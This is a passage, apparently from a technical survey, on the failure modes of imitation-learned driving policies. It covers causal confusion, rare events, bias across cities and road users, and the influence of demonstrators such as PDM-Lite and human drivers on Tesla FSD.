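3. Frames with large errors get a higher weight when the driving policy trains.

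If the 100 frames in which the program first presses the accelerator count ten times as much, copying the previous action adds 1,000 to the total error instead of 100. The policy that misreads 2 percent of lights adds about 420, so training now favours that policy.

Wen and colleagues tested the weighting on NoCrash in dense traffic:

| Policy | Success with speed as input | Success without speed |
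|---|---|---|
| One image | 42.7% | 9.2% |
| Several images | 33.0% | 25.7% |
| Several images, with weighting | 43.4% | 36.8% |

When speed was an input, weighting only raised the policy's performance to that of a policy that saw a single image. Weighting helped more when the policy had to infer motion from the images. The table also shows that developers cannot simply remove the speed input, because the single-image policy was almost useless without it.

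When Wen and colleagues gave the unexpected frames too much weight, the policy sometimes failed to stay in its lane. They also warn that weighting could favor frames with wrong labels. In recordings like NGSIM, the false jolts in acceleration would look like sudden decisions by the driver, and weighting would make the policy copy them more closely.

In a third approach, Chuang and colleagues train part of their network to take past images and predict only the change in the action, so training does little to make it pass on the previous action itself. The rest of the network processes the current image. In dense traffic in the training town, this design raised the number of successful drives from 34 to 52 out of 100. In the test with copied images, the share of needless stops fell from 41 to 16 percent.

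Making the policy accelerate more could replace standstills with collisions, so Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) counted both in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*. They compressed an overhead view of the scene into 128 variables and used a statistical test to find which helped predict the car's future speed. Only two passed, and a small network set the speed from these. In CARLA, this method reduced restart failures by more than 75 percent and collisions by more than 30 percent compared with earlier methods. Such a test identifies true causes only if the data include every variable that matters, which is hard to guarantee on a real road.

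Developers also hide some cues during training, as Waymo did with the car's past motion. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) describes two newer planners, PLUTO and PlanTF, whose training sometimes leaves out the car ahead or hides the ego vehicle's state.

Current models still get stuck. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) examined eight end-to-end models on Bench2Drive, a popular closed-loop benchmark in CARLA. The benchmark's comfort score rose almost in step with the time a model spent standing still, so the models ranked as most comfortable were those that got stuck most often. The paper does not trace the standstills to causal confusion, and other faults could cause them. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) calls reliance on such shortcuts an open challenge and notes that some policies achieve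 competitive results using only the car's own state and its route.

### Causal confusion or covariate shift

Researchers agree that these failures occur but disagree about their cause. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) attributes them to covariate shift caused by the policy's own actions. A policy that wrongly brakes receives its own braking as an input a moment later and brakes again. This feedback leads it into situations the demonstrator rarely met, such as standing at a green light for a minute.

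Spencer and colleagues object to the causal account mainly because nothing was hidden in de Haan and colleagues' experiments. De Haan and colleagues treat the previous state and action as a confounder, a common cause that makes the false cue and the driver's next action occur together. But the recordings contained both the previous state and the previous action, so a network could have learned the true relationship from them. With unlimited data covering every situation, and a network able to represent the demonstrator's behaviour, cloning would reproduce that behaviour. Spencer and colleagues conclude that the failures come from too little data or an unsuitable network.

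The traffic-light example supports Spencer and colleagues' argument, since the zero-speed rule does better only because the network misreads some lights. They also repeated earlier experiments in which cloning had done badly, including those of de Haan and colleagues, and got reasonable results with better optimisation and different networks. However, none of these experiments was a driving task, and Spencer and colleagues consider the standard tests too easy to show the errors that build up in real driving.

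They accept that de Haan and colleagues would be right if some causes were unobserved. Recorded driving probably contains many unobserved causes. A driver may brake at the sound of a horn or for a pedestrian outside the camera's view, and most traffic-light states in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset are missing or unknown. Even in Codevilla and colleagues' simulator, the demonstrator knew the position of everything in the scene, while the policy had only one camera image and the car's speed. If the true cause is missing from the input, the car's speed may be the best predictor available, no matter how much data the policy is trained on.

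The two explanations also lead to different remedies. De Haan and colleagues test which cues the policy should use. Spencer and colleagues run the policy in a simulator and give more weight to recorded examples of the situations where it spends its time. If the policy got stuck at a green light, their method would give much more weight to the 200 frames in which the light is green and the program accelerates. The method requires the demonstrator to have visited, at least occasionally, every situation the policy reaches. Spencer and colleagues prove that it can then keep errors from compounding without new labels from the demonstrator, but they report no driving results.

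More data cannot help with one kind of shortcut. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies robot arms controlled by a large model that stays fixed. When the model makes a mistake, a human operator takes over, and a small module learns a correction to add to the model's action. If the model would move the gripper 5 millimetres and the operator moves it 2, the correction is 2 − 5 = −3 millimetres.

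If the module also receives the model's action as an input, it can produce the −5 by reversing the sign of that input, and only has to learn the operator's 2 from the images. Adding the module's output to the model's action then cancels the model's action. Guo and colleagues prove that, for any dataset, training the module this way is equivalent to training it to copy the operator's whole action from scratch. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the large model succeeded 57.5 percent of the time on its own. With a correction module, it succeeded 95 percent of the time if the module did not receive the model's action, and 40 percent if it did.

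Guo and colleagues distinguish this from the inertia and copycat problems because the model's action is part of the label, whereas a car's speed or previous action only helps to predict the label. Their proof therefore does not rule out more data as a cure for a policy that fails to restart. In driving, the proof would apply to a module that learns from a safety driver's takeovers to correct an existing policy and receives that policy's planned action as an input. With enough takeovers to learn the whole task, the module could still drive well, but it would gain nothing from the policy it was supposed to correct.

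## Rare situations and unfamiliar places

Most driving is uneventful, so even a long recording can lack the events that matter most for safety. A thousand hours at an average of 40 km/h covers 40,000 km. If an event, such as a car coming the wrong way down a slip road, happens once in 100,000 km on average, that much driving should contain 40,000 / 100,000 = 0.4 of them. If such events occur independently and at a constant rate, the probability of recording none is

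$$P(0) = e^{-0.4} \approx 0.67$$

A developer would need to record about 300,000 km of driving, or 7,500 hours, for a 95 percent chance of capturing at least one example. Ten examples would take 25,000 hours on average. Real events also cluster by place and weather, so a given recording is more likely to contain none.

A policy might drive safely without examples of one such event, but there are many other kinds, which engineers call the long tail. Each kind occurs rarely, but together they matter for safety. Suppose there are 100 kinds, each occurring once in 100,000 km. The thousand-hour dataset would then contain about 40 events in total but no examples of about 67 of the kinds. A car would meet one of the missing kinds about every 1,500 km, or 37 hours of driving.

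Developers can search much larger logs for such events, as Waymo did for its end-to-end dataset. According to *UniUGP* (2025), a paper from ByteDance, the events in that dataset make up less than 0.003 percent of daily driving. If that is a share of driving time, a thousand hours of ordinary driving would contain less than two minutes of such events.

### How a low average hides large errors

A policy can also do badly in rare situations that the dataset does contain, because training minimises the average error over all frames. Suppose 1 percent of frames show something unusual, and two policies have these errors in their planned paths:

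| Policy | Error in ordinary frames (99%) | Error in rare frames (1%) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 m | 3.00 m | 0.228 m |
| B | 0.25 m | 0.50 m | 0.253 m |

Training would favour policy A, even though an error of 3 metres can put the car in the next lane. Cutting the error in ordinary frames by one centimetre lowers the average error about as much as cutting the error in rare frames by a metre.

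Squaring the errors gives large ones more weight. B would then have the lower average here, 0.064 against 0.130 for A. But if the rare frames made up only 0.1 percent of the data, A would have the lower average by this measure too.

Difficult scenes also have little effect on average test scores in nuScenes, because most of its scenes are easy, as Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *CoIRL-AD*. They trained a policy with both imitation and rewards, and tested it separately on the scenes where an imitation-only model had the largest path errors or the most collisions. Their policy's advantage over that model was much larger on these scenes than on the full test set. However, this comparison favours the new policy, since the scenes were chosen because the imitation-only model did worst on them.

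### Uneven datasets

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Enhanced Differentiable Trajectory Planning for IoT-Enabled Autonomous Driving*, sorted about 20 million nuPlan scenarios into four classes: simple, constrained interaction, complex and rare. Simple scenarios dominate, and complex and rare ones make up only a small proportion. nuPlan contains 1,200 hours of driving, or about 4.3 million seconds, so there are more than four scenarios per second. Many of them must overlap, and one unusual event can be counted several times.

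Even ordinary manoeuvres are unevenly represented. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) gives counts for a training set that combines nuScenes with MM-AU, a collection of accident videos:

| Manoeuvre | Clips | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 8,634 | 55.2% |
| Stopping | 5,037 | 32.2% |
| Right turn | 1,095 | 7.0% |
| Left turn | 873 | 5.6% |

The classes are rough. A clip counts as a turn if the car moves at least 2 metres sideways, so a lane change could also count. The share of clips with a real turn across oncoming traffic is probably well below 5.6 percent. A clip counts as "stopping" if the car moves forward 2 metres or less, which includes cars that were already standing still.

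Interactions with other cars can be just as scarce. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a policy for adaptive cruise control, which has to respond to the car ahead. The two types of scenario that included this interaction made up only 6.2 and 8.4 percent of the data.

The earlier description of D2CAV as an even mix of manoeuvres, recorded to correct this imbalance, comes from the survey by Wang and colleagues, but the original paper contradicts it. In *A Maneuver-based Urban Driving Dataset and Model for Cooperative Vehicle Applications*, Toghi, Grover and colleagues (2020) write that they built D2CAV because existing datasets did not divide driving into labelled manoeuvres and because labels added afterwards are unreliable. They also describe their own distribution of manoeuvres as imbalanced.

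Toghi and colleagues had three drivers, one aggressive, one moderate and one conservative, drive a Ford Focus around Orlando for about 1,000 minutes. The driver announced each manoeuvre beforehand to a passenger, who logged the label. This makes the labels more reliable, but a driver who announces a hard brake is not reacting to a sudden hazard. Recordings of planned manoeuvres can therefore include many examples of hard braking but none of the situations that require it.

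### Rare conditions, interactions and combinations

Wang and colleagues' survey divides extreme driving situations into natural conditions, such as darkness or heavy rain, and complex interactions between road users. Data on natural conditions is easier to collect because a developer can send cars out in winter or at night, and the survey describes this data as increasingly mature. Interactions are harder to collect because a developer can't arrange for a cyclist to swerve around an opening car door in normal traffic.

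A situation can also be rare even though each of its elements is common. Suppose that 2 percent of driving takes place on snow, 1 percent consists of turns across oncoming traffic, and a pedestrian is crossing nearby 5 percent of the time. A thousand hours of driving then contain 20 hours of snow, 10 hours of such turns and 50 hours with pedestrians. If the three are independent, they coincide for 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00001 of the time, or 36 seconds in total. The true figure would be higher, because pedestrians are more common at junctions. Still, a dataset with many hours of each element can have almost no examples of a particular combination. Whether the policy can work out the right response to the combination from its separate elements depends on the network as well as the data.

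Road works, for example, put familiar objects such as cones, barriers and lane markings into unfamiliar arrangements. *Dash2Sim* (2026) reconstructed drives through work zones from dashcam videos. Existing planners did poorly on these drives without further training. Training on reconstructed drives from a single city improved every measure, and training on drives from 17 cities improved the results further. The gain from more cities suggests that work zones differ from place to place.

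### Place as a separate bias

Collecting more driving data in the same place eventually captures its rare events, but it does not show how people drive elsewhere. In Singapore, where people drive on the left, drivers cross the oncoming lane when they turn right. Drivers in Boston cross it when they turn left, so data from Boston will not include such a right turn, however much is collected.

Traffic lights usually hang on the far side of the junction in the United States but stand near the stop line in much of Europe, so a network trained in one region may look for them in the wrong part of the image in the other. Laws also vary. Most American states let drivers turn right at a red light after stopping, which is illegal in many other countries unless a sign or signal permits it.

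Local habits can be the hardest difference between places to notice. In Pittsburgh, drivers often let the first car waiting to turn left go ahead of oncoming traffic when the light turns green. A policy that copied this custom from accurate recordings of competent drivers would still be dangerous in other cities, where it would pull out in front of oncoming drivers who do not intend to wait.

### Training in one city and testing in another

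*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) measured how location affects planning, separately from perception. Its policies received the road layout and the nearby vehicles directly instead of through cameras, so failures could not come from poor detection. One policy was trained by behaviour cloning on 3,200 nine-second nuPlan scenarios from Boston, and another on the same number from Singapore. In a closed-loop simulator, each policy controlled all the moving vehicles in 800 test scenarios per city. A vehicle succeeded if it reached its goal in time.

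To find out how much of the loss came from traffic driving on the opposite side of the road, they also tested each policy on a mirror image of the other city's map, which put traffic on the side the policy had learned.

| Test map | Success, trained in Boston | Success, trained in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 55.8% | 36.7% |
| Boston, mirrored | – | 38.2% |
| Singapore | 42.3% | 55.5% |
| Singapore, mirrored | 44.0% | – |

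In Singapore, the policy trained on Boston data had a success rate 13 percentage points below the local policy's, and in Boston the policy trained on Singapore data was 19 points below the local one. Mirroring the map recovered less than 2 points in each case, so most of the loss had other causes. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues suggest lane widths, junction layout and traffic density.

Mirroring has a small effect on the success measure, but that measure does not penalize reaching the goal on the wrong side of the road, so the side can still matter for safety. In one scene in Singapore, two vehicles running the Boston policy both drifted to the right and collided head-on after 3.3 seconds. A similar collision happened in Boston with the Singapore policy.

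When the Boston policy drove in Singapore, it left the road in 36.0 percent of cases and hit another vehicle in 3.9 percent, with some overlap. In another 20.5 percent, it ran out of time. In one example, two vehicles drifted off a street that was narrower than those in the policy's training data. However, with eight hours of training data, both policies were weak even in the cities where they were trained, and a policy trained on thousands of hours might lose less performance in a new city.

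Wang, Rahmani and colleagues then adapted the Boston policy without any recordings of driving in Singapore. They generated traffic on Singapore's map, using its speed limits and typical traffic density, and let copies of the policy drive among one another. They rewarded the policy for reaching its goal and penalized it for colliding, leaving the road or straying too far from how the original Boston policy drove. The policy's success rate in Singapore rose from 42 percent to between 87 and 94 percent.

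That is far above the 55.5 percent of the policy cloned from Singapore's own drivers, so much of the gain must come from the practice itself. The local map also mattered, since the same kind of practice on Boston's roads helped much less in Singapore. Adding 3,200 scenarios of human driving from Singapore improved the result only modestly. A map and a simulator can therefore replace many local recordings for road layout, but they can't supply customs like Pittsburgh's. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues name local driving culture as a remaining limitation.

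The policy in *TerraZero* (2026) learned by driving among copies of itself, without human demonstrations. When it trained only on maps of American cities, it scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left, compared with 0.748 for a policy whose training maps included Singapore. It had apparently learned to follow the direction of the lanes on the map instead of always keeping right. A policy therefore does not necessarily become biased towards one side of the road, even if every training map has traffic on that side.

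Recordings from other cities can still help. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) further trained an existing planner on three of nuPlan's four cities. When Singapore was the city left out, this training reduced the sideways error of the planned paths there from 8.64 to 5.60 metres, even though the other three cities are all American. That error is still wider than a lane, and the test was open-loop.

#### Tests with cameras

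Policies that use camera images also lose accuracy in a new city, but these tests mix errors in planning with errors in detection. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained SparseDrive, an end-to-end model, on the Boston part of nuScenes and tested it open-loop in Boston and three districts of Singapore:

| Test area | Path error | Planned paths with a collision |
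|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 0.51% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.45% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.10% |

The three districts have the same traffic law and drive on the same side of the road, but their collision rates differ by a factor of five. Some of that difference may be chance, because rates this low depend on few collisions. The streets may also be harder to drive in some districts than in others, and the experiment has no policy trained in Singapore for comparison. Adjusting the model while it ran in the new city recovered 10 to 36 percent of the lost path accuracy.

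Zheng and colleagues tested the opposite direction. Their imitation-only model, trained in Singapore, had an average path error of 0.93 metres in Boston and a collision rate of about 0.69 percent, inferred from their reported product of the two. On the usual nuScenes split, which has both cities in its training and test data, the same model had an error of 0.66 metres and a collision rate of 0.22 percent. Part of the difference may come from the Singapore-trained model having less training data. With rewards added to its training, its collision rate in Boston was 0.22 percent. *RoCA* (2025) also found that the training method matters, using one that more than halved the collision rate of a Boston-trained model in Singapore, to 0.211 percent, without any data from Singapore.

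*ScenePilot-4K* (2026) offers some evidence on which abilities decline most in unfamiliar countries. It trained a model that reads images and text on 200,000 samples from China, then tested it on 100,000 samples from each of four other groups of countries. Descriptions of the scene remained accurate, and estimates of distance and position got somewhat worse. Motion planning declined the most, especially the choice of manoeuvre. Training on countries that drive on the right and testing on those that drive on the left gave a similar pattern. The model answered questions about images and did not drive, but the results suggest it could often describe a foreign scene correctly and still fail to work out what a driver should do there.

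### What Wayve has published about new countries

Developers usually prepare a policy for a new city by recording people driving there and training it further on that data. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues cite Waymo's plan, announced in April 2025, to collect data in Tokyo with human drivers. Wayve has published its own figures for how much local data it needed, but they rest on a performance measure that it has not defined publicly.

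Wayve developed its system in Britain and began testing in the United States in late 2024. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that the system did worse there at first, then improved fivefold after 100 hours of American data and 40-fold after another 400. By then, eight weeks into data collection, it performed about as well as in Britain. UKTN (2025) also puts the total at 500 hours. A Wayve press release in Automotive World says the system's early results in Germany were three times better than its first results in America, which the company attributes to the variety of data the system had already been trained on. UKTN reports that performance in Japan doubled after a month of collecting local data.

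These figures suggest that a policy with broad training needs hundreds of hours of data from a new country, compared with the many thousands used to build the policy. They do not show that the policy can handle that country's rare events. At 40 km/h, 500 hours of driving covers 20,000 km, and an event that happens on average once in 100,000 km has an 82 percent chance of being absent from the data. The older data may cover the event if it has the same form in both countries, but the policy may have no example of an event that depends on local law or habits.

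Wayve also tests its system in cities for which it has little or no data. Its *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes driving in 90 cities in 90 days with one model and no retraining. Wayve had no earlier data from 14 percent of the cities and only sparse data from partners for another 47 percent. People supervised all of the driving, which totaled more than 10,000 hours, but Wayve does not say how often they had to intervene.

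By February 2026 the total had passed 500 cities, according to a company release published by Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor. The training data came from more than 70 countries, so a city could be new to the system even if the data already included that country's rules and signs.

### Rare road users

Averaging gives little weight to errors around people who rarely appear in the data, just as it does to errors in rare events. Suppose a driver always moves a metre to the left to pass a cyclist, and such passes make up 1 percent of frames. A policy that ignores cyclists and drives straight on is a metre off in those frames, which adds only one centimetre to its average error. The policy could ignore cyclists even if the cameras detected every one perfectly.

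Which road users are rare in the training data depends on where it was collected. In City AM's *Wayve*, an article on the company's plans for London, a Wayve executive says that London has ten times as many vulnerable road users, including pedestrians and cyclists, as San Francisco. If that is right, a policy trained in San Francisco would have far fewer examples of how to drive around them than one trained in London.

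There is little direct evidence that planners treat rare road users worse. Researchers who compare pedestrians by age or skin colour mostly test detectors, the programs that find people in images, so the evidence for these groups covers whether a car detects someone, not how it then responds. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues could have tested planning separately in their simulations, but they counted only collisions between vehicles.

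Zheng and colleagues show one scene in which their imitation-only model keeps going while pedestrians cross ahead, and the version trained with rewards stops. Both versions work from camera images, so the imitation-only model may have missed the pedestrians, or it may have detected them and planned badly. Codevilla and colleagues observed that policies reacted better to common car models and colours, which could also be due to either detection or planning.

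A direct test would give a planner the exact position and speed of every road user in a scene, replace a car with a cyclist moving in the same way, and compare how much room the planner leaves each. It would also need a standard for the right amount of room, because human drivers may pass cyclists too closely.

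## Whose driving is copied

If the drivers in a dataset leave cyclists plenty of room but roll through stop signs, a policy that copies them accurately will do both. Recording the same drivers for longer or with better sensors would only help the policy copy them more accurately.

### When drivers disagree

Suppose a skip stands in the middle of a wide one-way street. Half the drivers pass 1.5 metres to the left of its centre and half pass 1.5 metres to the right, and the view ahead is the same for all of them. If $y$ is the policy's sideways position as it reaches the skip, its average squared error is

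$$\tfrac{1}{2}(y-1.5)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(y+1.5)^2 = y^2 + 2.25$$

The average squared error is smallest at $y = 0$, so the policy drives into the skip, which no driver did. The absolute error averages 1.5 metres for every position from one path to the other, so hitting the skip counts as no worse than passing it. If 60 percent of drivers go left, the squared error is smallest 0.3 metres left of centre, where the car still hits the skip. The absolute error is smallest on the left-hand path, so minimising it copies the majority, which is safe only if the majority drove safely.

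A policy can avoid averaging the drivers' paths by considering several paths and giving each a probability. *AXE* (2026), a report on an entry in a driving competition, compares each candidate path with the recorded one at eight moments, half a second apart, and gives closer candidates a larger share of the target probability. For a driver who went left, applying this rule to a single point beside the skip gives the left-hand path 98.9 percent and the path into the skip 1.1 percent. Averaged over all the drivers, the probabilities are about 49 percent for each side and 1 percent for the skip.

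These probabilities reflect how often drivers chose a path, not how safe it was. *AXE* therefore also trains the network to predict whether each candidate path would cause a collision, leave the road or make progress. The collision and off-road predictions each have three times the weight of imitation in training. *Person2Drive* instead groups simulator recordings by driver, so that researchers can study how a policy copies one person's style rather than a mixture of styles.

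Averaging does less harm to speed than to direction. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) used a demonstrator program in CARLA that aimed for only four speeds (29, 18, 7 and 0 km/h). TransFuser, the policy trained on its driving, aimed for every speed in between. For example, it slowed for green lights because they might turn red.

Jaeger and colleagues then separated the path from the speed and had the policy give a probability for each of the four speeds. They measured the results with CARLA's driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction.

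| Policy output | Driving score | Collisions with vehicles per km | Collisions with fixed objects per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions at fixed times (path and speed combined) | 49 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Path, with the most likely speed | 40 | 1.25 | 0.03 |
| Path, with the average of the speeds, weighted by probability | 50 | 0.83 | 0.02 |

Always choosing the most likely speed caused the most collisions with vehicles. If the policy gives 29 km/h a probability of 70 percent and stopping 30 percent, driving at the weighted average of about 20 km/h leaves more time to react than 29 km/h would. But when a car turns across oncoming traffic, crossing at half speed may be worse than either waiting or crossing at full speed.

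Averaging can also occur with a single, consistent demonstrator if it has information that the policy lacks. Suppose a program drives past a parked van ten times and brakes on only one pass, at 4 m/s², because its input on that pass includes a pedestrian hidden behind the van. The policy's camera shows the same view every time. A policy trained to minimise squared error would learn to brake at 0.4 m/s² on every pass, and one trained to minimise absolute error would learn not to brake at all. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) makes the general point that a policy copying a better-informed teacher can learn only the statistical average of the teacher's actions.

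### A demonstrator that braked too early

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, tested how much the demonstrator's style matters. They made minimal changes to TransFuser++, an existing policy that uses a camera and lidar, and concentrated on its training data. The demonstrator was PDM-Lite, a rule-based program that receives the exact position and motion of every road user in CARLA and projects their movements two seconds ahead.

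Most of the tests used 400 short routes in a town that was not in the training data. Each route included one of 36 kinds of difficult situation. PDM-Lite, the driver the policy learned to copy, scored 99 out of 100 on these routes, so any weakness in the policy was unlikely to come from copying a poor driver.

By default, PDM-Lite slowed for a pedestrian about to step into the road, even if a parked vehicle still hid most of the person from the camera. Zimmerlin and colleagues made it brake later and harder, so that it stopped about four metres from the pedestrian, who was by then in plain view. Policies trained on the adjusted driving hit about a quarter as many pedestrians, though PDM-Lite's own rate of pedestrian collisions did not change.

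A passenger would probably have preferred the original version, which slowed early, as a careful driver might after glimpsing feet under a van, but the policy could not see the reason for the braking. Zimmerlin and colleagues think the later version helped because it always paired braking with the same clear cue, a pedestrian directly in front of the car. They do not report the collision counts behind the fourfold reduction, so the precision of that figure is uncertain. PDM-Lite's own rate did not change, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the policy improved because its demonstrator had become safer.

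Some of the problem remained. On a dark road, the policy failed to brake for a pedestrian who became visible only when the headlights reached them, a few frames before the collision. PDM-Lite would have braked earlier, so the recordings probably contained no example of a car moving at speed that close to a pedestrian. The policy also failed to make way for emergency vehicles coming from behind. It had no rear camera, and lidar alone cannot distinguish an ambulance from a van.

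#### Weighting and filtering the frames

Zimmerlin and colleagues also examined the common practice of giving rare classes more weight to correct for uneven data. TransFuser++ chooses among eight target speeds, and its training had given rarer speeds more weight. Stopping, the most common, had a weight of 0.29, while 16 m/s had a weight of 4.76. An error in a frame where the demonstrator's target was to stop therefore counted about a sixteenth as much as an error in a frame where the target was 16 m/s.

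Removing the weights raised the driving score from 82 to 85, averaged over three training runs that varied by about one point. Stopping is common because cars spend so long at red lights, and the weights made it count for little in training. Braking for a pedestrian belongs to the same class, so it counted for little too. Wen and colleagues' weighting avoids this fault because it favours frames where the action changes unexpectedly, which would include the moment when the braking starts.

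The third experiment used a similar idea to remove frames. The researchers kept every frame in which the target speed changed by more than 0.1 m/s from the previous frame or the direction of the path changed by more than 0.5 degrees. They also kept a random 14 percent of the others. This removed 49 percent of the data. They trained for twice as many passes over the remaining data to keep the number of training steps about the same.

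On CARLA's official leaderboard, which uses secret routes, the score went from 5.2 to 5.6. Identical policies can differ by more than a point there, so the result shows no clear loss but does not establish an improvement. It also does not show that half the drives were unnecessary, because the experiment removed individual frames, which are nearly identical to their neighbours, rather than whole drives.

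The leaderboard scores are low partly because its routes are long and every infraction multiplies the score by a number below 1. Zimmerlin and colleagues found that this rewards a policy for giving up. If $x$ is the share of the route completed, $L$ its length in kilometres and $I$ the factor by which infractions reduce the score per kilometre, the expected score is roughly

$$DS(x) = 100\,x\,I^{xL}$$

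which is highest at $x = 1/(L \ln(1/I))$. For their policy, with $L = 10.3$ and $I = 0.43$, this is 0.115, or 1.18 km. They therefore made the car stop for good after 1.5 km. On public test routes in the unfamiliar town, this raised the score from 1.08 to 3.73, although the car completed 11 percent of the distance instead of 50. Multiplying the share completed by $I$ alone would remove the incentive, and they recommend that future competitions do so. The comparison of filtered and unfiltered data says little about the later parts of the leaderboard's routes, since the car never drove them.

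On Bench2Drive, the same policy completed 67 percent of routes without an infraction, twice as many as the next best system. Zimmerlin and colleagues attribute part of this lead to the policy's demonstrator, PDM-Lite, because the other systems learned from a different one. The networks also differed, so the comparison cannot show how much of the lead came from PDM-Lite.

### Limiting what the demonstrator knows

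Training a policy on a demonstrator with full knowledge of the simulator is common enough to have a name, "learning by cheating", after a 2019 paper. In the years that followed, better demonstrators produced better policies, and researchers mostly tried to make the demonstrator drive as well as possible. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, argue that this no longer works, because policies have stopped improving well below the level of their demonstrators. They changed PDM-Lite so that its driving depended on what the policy could observe:

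- It ignored road users outside the camera's view, allowing for weather and time of day, and traffic lights that the camera did not capture.
- It braked for visible hazards nearby, instead of relying only on exact predictions of who would collide.
- It drove more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and left more room for oncoming cars when turning across their path.
- It drove no faster than the speed limit or the surrounding traffic, whichever was lower. The policy was not told the limit and could not always see a sign.

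They then trained the same network on the same amount of driving from each demonstrator, about 40 hours:

| | Longest6 v2 (routes of about 2 km) | Bench2Drive (routes of about 150 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy copying PDM-Lite | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Policy copying the restricted version | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| PDM-Lite itself | 73 | 97.0 |
| Restricted version itself | 73 | 96.8 |

The restricted demonstrator drove about as well as the original, but the policy that copied it scored about 50% higher on the longer routes than the policy that copied the original. This gain is much larger than the variation between the three training runs. The gain was small on the short routes, perhaps because a car that covers only 150 metres has fewer chances to make mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues later reached a score of 62 on the longer routes by changing the network and adding more data and sensors. They attribute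 most of the remaining gap to behaviour cloning itself, including the way errors compound.

Engineers have to make such restrictions by hand, rule by rule, but when the demonstrator is itself a learned policy, training can impose them. In *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) and *RAIL* (2026), the teacher acts only on information that the student can recover from its own observations, so it learns from the start to do without the rest. If the goal is hidden from the student, for instance, the teacher has to search for it too, and the student can copy the search. *RAIL* describes the gap between teacher and student without this restriction as irreducible, so further recordings of the same teacher would not close it.

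Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to human drivers. People also react to things the policy can't observe, such as a siren or a school they remember is round the corner. Asking people to drive as if they knew less would be impractical and possibly dangerous, so the remedy for human data is more likely to be giving the policy extra sensors, a longer memory or a map.

### Rolling stops and speeding

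Human drivers also have habits that a developer may not want to copy. In August 2023, Elon Musk live-streamed a drive in a Tesla running a new version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), the company's driver-assistance system. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports that the car slowed at a stop sign but did not halt. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said only 0.5 percent of people in Tesla's data came to a full stop. Musk said Tesla had trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted.

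According to Musk, no line of code told the car to stop at a stop sign, so rolling stops had to be corrected through training. If 0.5 percent of stops are full stops, there are 199 rolling stops for every full one. A developer could discard nearly all of the rolling stops, or count each full stop 199 times to give the two equal weight. Training the model to predict several possible actions would not be enough, because rolling through would still be the most likely one.

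Tesla has since applied for approval in Europe, and its 2026 application, *Article 39*, describes a network that learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". In tests on fixed routes in six European cities, safety drivers intervened at 191 of 2,707 stop signs (7.1 percent) and in 0.8 percent of tests at intersections. Drivers were to take over for safety or to prevent a traffic violation. Tesla does not separate the two, so the figures cannot show whether rolling stops were the reason for the interventions.

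Tesla also requests permission for the system to exceed the detected speed limit, in certain cases, to match the surrounding traffic. Its evidence is 708 randomly chosen moments from its European test cars when the car was above the detected limit and at least one other vehicle was travelling the same way. After Tesla excluded slow traffic, 680 moments remained. In 668 of these, or 98 percent, the car was going no faster than the median speed of the vehicles around it. In the other 12, it was going no faster than the fastest of them.

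Tesla argues that the function corrects for misread speed limits. If a car detects a limit of 50 km/h on a road where everyone is driving at 80, the traffic is good evidence that the detected limit is wrong, and driving at 50 could be dangerous. But everyone might be speeding. The study does not distinguish between these cases, and it compares the car's speed with that of other traffic rather than with the true limit. The car can also pass this comparison easily, because it cannot drive faster than a car ahead of it in the same lane for long. Every sample came from a moment when the car was over the detected limit, so the study cannot show how often the car exceeds that limit.

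The application also contains broader safety evidence. On North American roads other than highways, Tesla reports 40 to 69 percent fewer major collisions per mile with FSD than when people drove its cars themselves with active safety features. The figures for FSD reflect the combined performance of the system and its supervising driver. Tesla acknowledges that the comparison does not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the driving, and is not a causal estimate. It therefore cannot show that exceeding the speed limit is safe.

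The main objection is that a common habit can still be unlawful or unsafe. Sweden's transport administration has argued that letting an automated system systematically exceed the speed limit could weaken the law and reduce the promised safety benefit of automation, according to 周 (2026), *自动驾駛可以超速？*, a Chinese news article based on Reuters reports. In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, called for two speed functions to be rejected.

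One of the functions, Contextual Max Speed, adjusts to the flow of traffic. The other, Speed Offset, allows speeds above the legal limit (Claims Journal, *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns*, 2026). Tesla designed this setting, so speeding under it is not evidence that the network copied speeding from human drivers.

A driver who takes one second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s² can stop from 30 km/h in 12.7 metres. At 33 km/h, 10 percent faster, the car is still moving at 19 km/h when it reaches that point. At 45 km/h, 50 percent faster, it has barely begun to brake there and is still moving at almost 45 km/h. Matching the speed of other cars may make overtaking and tailgating less likely, but it does not protect a child who steps out 13 metres ahead.

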